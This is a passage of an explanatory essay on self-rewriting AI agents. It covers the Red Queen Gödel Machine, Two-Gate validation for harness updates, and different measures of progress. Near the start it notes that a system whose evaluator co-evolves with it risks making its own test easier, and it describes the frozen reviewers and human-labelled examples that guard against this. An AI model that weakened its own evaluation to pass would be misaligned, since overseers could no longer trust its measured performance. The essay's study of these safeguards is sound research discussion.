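DGM and HGM keep the same test throughout. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agents, which creates the risk that the system will make its own test easier. The system divides the search into periods and grades every agent's work in a period with one frozen evaluator, such as a code reviewer. Other evaluators evolve in the meantime. At the end of the period, one of them can replace the current evaluator only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as patches that people had accepted or rejected.

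The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because combining old and new scores would mix two measures. The robot would have the same problem if it compared its distances from before and after discovering the wall.

The fixed examples limit how much worse a new reviewer can be than the one it replaces. If the estimate of each reviewer's accuracy is off by at most η, a replacement can lower the true accuracy by at most 2η. With η at 0.02, ten replacements could lower it by up to 0.4. When the system compares reviewers exactly on the full set of examples, their accuracy on that set rises with every replacement.

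On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1 per cent of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0 per cent for a search with fixed evaluators and 68.8 per cent for the model alone at the same reasoning effort. Iacob and colleagues also evolved agents that write scientific papers, which have no objective test. They could rank these agents only within a period, and used outside AI judges to compare them afterwards.

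These results don't show how much the agents gained from getting better at modifying themselves. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that neither HGM nor the Red Queen system was compared, as DGM was, with a fixed agent that makes all the edits on the same budget.

### Updates that do more good than harm

When an agent updates itself, it may learn to do tasks it used to fail but get worse at tasks it used to pass. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when such an update is still an improvement. A harness is the set of prompts, code and tools that turns a language model into an agent. In this theory, the agent rewrites its harness while the model stays fixed.

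Let J be the agent's average reward over the tasks that users bring, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Z be its failure rate. An update changes J by

J(new) − J(old) = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on retained tasks)

Let Z be the share of tasks the old agent fails, and let L be the contribution of those tasks to the change in J. Retained tasks are the ones the old agent already does successfully. Let D be the average size of the change on retained tasks, whether up or down. In the worst case every change on these tasks is a loss, so J rises by at least L − (1 − Z)D. For example, if the robot fails 40 per cent of its deliveries, L is 0.10, and D is 0.05, then J rises by at least 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07.

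The agent has to estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues' acceptance rule, Two-Gate validation, approves an update if the estimate of L is at least τ, the estimate of D is at most δ, and the guaranteed gain Δ is positive:

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and each ε bounds the error in one of the estimates. If τ is 0.10, δ is 0.05, Ẑ is 0.4 and every error bound is 0.02, then Δ is about 0.037.

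The main guarantee is that the probability of adopting an update with a true gain below Δ is at most a chosen limit β. With high probability, the final agent is also better than the first by at least the sum of the Δ values of the adopted updates.

The guarantee assumes that rewards stay between 0 and 1 and that the agent's updates don't change the mix of tasks it receives. The second assumption could easily fail, since people may give a better robot harder deliveries. The agent also needs suitably sampled test tasks and fresh comparison data after each update it adopts. J measures reward, which may differ from what users want. If the two differ by at most 0.01 for every result, the guaranteed gain in what users want is up to 0.02 smaller.

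Because the rule counts all permitted change on retained tasks as a loss, it can't approve updates near perfect performance. If Z is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, it can't approve any update once J reaches 0.955, even with no estimation error. Cai and colleagues' second rule measures the actual losses and can go beyond this ceiling. But in the worst case, the number of test runs still grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − J) as J approaches 1.

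An illustration of the theory uses DS-1000, a benchmark of data science coding problems. Three methods each produced 96 proposed updates. In repeated tests on separate tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of the proposals met a target of L at least 0.05 and D at most 0.50, though these figures were highly uncertain. The validation step approved two proposals from one method and none from the other two. It rejected one proposal with an estimated L of 0.146 because the lower confidence bound was only 0.038. Further tests showed that this proposal raised average reward by at least 0.056 on the separate tasks.

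This is useful evidence that a cautious rule can reject good updates when it has few test tasks. It is weaker evidence about the guarantee, because the target was so loose. With L at 0.05 and D at 0.50, the inequality guarantees a gain only if the old agent fails more than 90 per cent of its tasks.

The theory specifies no metric on the space of modifications, and D isn't a metric either, because it isn't symmetric. Suppose three tasks are equally common, the old program solves only the first, and the new program solves the first two. D is 0 for the update, because the new program still solves the only task the old one solved. D is 1/2 for the reverse change, because the old program fails one of the two tasks the new one solves.

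Cai and colleagues use a distance between agents to limit the total change over many updates. The distance is the absolute difference between the two agents' expected rewards on each task, averaged over all tasks. In the example, it is 1/3 in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so it is a pseudometric, and agents that perform equally well on every task are at distance zero. Cai and colleagues construct two such agents whose outputs have an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence, because one gives an answer that the other never gives.

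### Three quantities called progress

Systems that rewrite themselves measure different things than a robot crossing a floor does. "Progress" can mean an agent's distance from a goal, its ability across tasks, or how much its program differs from an earlier version. The table shows how three events would affect each of these quantities for the floor robot.

| Quantity | What it compares | The robot drives from (4, 9) to (5, 9) | A better planner raises its success rate from 60 to 80 per cent | It reorganises its code without changing its behaviour |
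|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | A state and a goal region | Falls from 4 m to 3 m | No change | No change |
| Ability | A program and a set of tasks | No change | Rises by 20 points | No change |
| Distance between versions | Two programs | Zero | Above zero | Large if the measure compares code, zero if it compares results |

POWERPLAY, DGM, HGM, the Red Queen system and the rule in Cai and colleagues' theory all select for ability. The learning progress that MAGELLAN tracks is a change in ability. The Gödel machine's utility depends on both ability and the current situation, because a robot already near the bay can expect more reward than the same robot far away.

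The success of DGM and HGM counts against the broad claim that a system needs a distance between states to judge whether a rewrite has helped. It is not direct evidence against Nivel and Thórisson's narrower claim about distance functions, which concerns the distance to the goal.

In Ikon Flux, the state space also describes the machine's own code. A goal could therefore be a region of programs, such as all those that succeed in at least 80 per cent of deliveries, and a program that succeeds in 60 per cent would be 20 percentage points short. But HGM's results suggest that this shortfall is a poor guide to how much the program's descendants will improve. To predict that improvement, the system needs an estimate of what further edits can achieve, which can be a single number for each program.

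An agent's ability can also be treated as a distance. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers define an agent's loss in an environment as the best score that any agent in a given family gets there, minus the agent's own score. Suppose the best scores on the robot's floor are 10 without the wall and 8 with it. A specialist that scores 10 and 1 has losses of 0 and 7, while a generalist that scores 8 and 6 has losses of 2 and 2. They prefer the agent whose largest loss is smallest, which here is the generalist. They note that if the loss is read as a distance between an agent and an environment, the best agent lies at the centre of the environments. Because the loss relates an agent to an environment, it isn't a metric on states or on programs.

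Zimmermann and colleagues also consider agents that must avoid certain states forever. Such an agent has no goal region to approach, and they score its actions by the probability that it will never enter a forbidden state. In one example, an insurance company has a 4 per cent chance of ever going bankrupt, so its score is 96 per cent. This again gives one number for each action without measuring the distance between states.

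### Who chooses the dimensions

None of these experiments compared a system that used a distance between states with one that didn't, so they can't show whether a distance would have helped. They also provide little evidence about changes to the dimensions of a goal, because DGM and HGM edit code, prompts and tools, while the benchmark defines success.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to make modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. A system can do either of these things without restating its goal in new variables.

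POWERPLAY and the Red Queen system come closer to choosing their own dimensions of success. POWERPLAY chooses its tasks, but only from a set of possible descriptions that its designer fixed. In the Red Queen system, one evaluator that grades mathematical proofs writes its own list of milestones, which is a little like choosing those dimensions. It must still match human grades to take over. If the floor robot ran a search like DGM's, it could rewrite its route planner many times, but a person would still have decided that success means having both coordinates between 8 and 10.
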